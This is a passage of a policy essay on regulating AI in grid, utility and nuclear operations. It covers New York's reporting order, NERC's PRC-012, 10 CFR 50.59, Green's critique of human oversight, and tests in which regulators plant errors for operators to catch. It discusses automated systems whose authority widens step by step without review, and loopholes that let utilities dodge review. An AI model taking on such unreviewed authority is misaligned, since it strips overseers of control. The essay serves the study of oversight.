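New York has instead asked utilities to report how they use AI. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission began what Walton describes as an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) reports that the first filings were due in 60 days and that utilities must then report twice a year. If the 60 days ran from the 17 September vote, the deadline was 16 November. There seem to be no public accounts yet of what the utilities filed.

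The order binds utilities in the state and covers any use of AI, including the inspections, outage modelling and customer service that King (2026) mentions in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. It is much broader than the EU's high-risk category but also much lighter, because reporting a system doesn't restrict what the system may do.

The News International reports that utilities must explain how they use AI and whether each model is generative or a more traditional kind of machine learning. The transformer utility could truthfully report "machine learning for maintenance planning" each time as its system progressed from flagging faults to issuing work orders. The commission would learn far more if it also asked which actions each system could take without approval and what had changed since the last report. With reports every six months, it could spot a series of small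 increases in authority that no single filing would reveal.

### Older rules with sharper triggers

North America's mandatory reliability standards don't seem to set any general limit on what a utility may automate. They require the organisations that run the high-voltage grid to staff their real-time desks with certified operators, but don't specify how many of the decisions those operators must make themselves. NERC's 2024 white paper, which isn't a standard, discusses the operator's role in AI-assisted decisions.

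One standard requires transmission operators to have a monitor that alerts staff when the alarm software stops working, which is the failure that began the 2003 blackout. With the monitor, staff don't have to suspect a failure just because no alarms appear. A utility could monitor an AI system that operators rely on for warnings in the same way.

Another standard, PRC-012, comes closest to regulating the gradual widening of a system's authority. It covers remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting a power station when a certain line fails. The owner must submit a new scheme to the regional reliability coordinator, which normally has four months to review it. The owner must then resolve any reliability problems the coordinator finds before switching the scheme on. The same rules apply if the owner changes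 the conditions the scheme monitors, the actions it takes or its logic, unless the change only corrects an error.

A rule like this would have sent the expanded MCAS back for review, but PRC-012 has gaps. It doesn't cover the local networks where most fault restoration software works. A learned model that determines when to act may also fall outside NERC's definition, because the conditions it responds to may not be "predetermined". The definition also excludes automatic sequences that an operator starts by hand, so a utility might avoid the review by having an operator press "yes" to start each sequence, even if operators always pressed it.

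Nuclear regulation also covers small changes. Under a long-standing US rule, 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's owner can make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but must first check them against a list of criteria. The owner needs the commission's approval if a change would, for instance, more than minimally raise the likelihood of an accident or create the possibility of a new type of accident. Under industry guidance that the commission has endorsed, owners should fully evaluate any change from manual to automatic action, or the reverse, if it affects how the plant performs a safety-related function.

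US rules have also long reserved a reactor's controls for licensed operators. These rules may change, because President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations in May 2025. In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI that considers both how autonomous a system is and how much harm its failure could do. The paper offers principles and adds no legal requirements.

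Copying the nuclear approach across the grid would be expensive. A utility that adjusts its maintenance software every week could spend more time evaluating changes than planning repairs. The approach makes more sense for software that can open breakers or cut off customers, where changes should be rarer and mistakes do more harm.

### Whether anyone can do the overseeing

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies then make a flawed system look acceptable, because someone is supposedly checking it, and shift responsibility from the officials who chose the system to the person overseeing it.

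Green was writing about decisions such as who gets bail or benefits, but some grid rules have the same weakness. NERC's exclusion for sequences started by hand depends on an operator's click, but doesn't require that the operator be able to judge the sequence. The Commission's draft puts anomaly detection outside the high-risk class partly because an operator checks the results. This conflicts with another statement in the draft, reported by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, that human involvement doesn't prevent a system from being high-risk.

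Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm. Green doesn't propose dropping the oversight duty, which would leave some systems with even less scrutiny.

A grid regulator could get such evidence by testing operators. To check that they catch more than 80% of dangerous switching proposals, it could plant 60 bad proposals over a year and require operators to catch at least 54. A team that catches 80% would have only about a 3% chance of passing, while one that catches 95% would have about a 97% chance. The regulator would need to choose the planted errors itself, because a utility could choose ones that are easy to spot, and it would need to plant them during both busy and quiet shifts.

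If the operators failed the test, the utility could give them more time or better information and test them again. It could also stop counting them as a safeguard and rely on hard limits, or keep the system advisory. For decisions that nobody has time to check, such as tripping a line in a tenth of a second, the regulator could skip the test and require evidence about the software.
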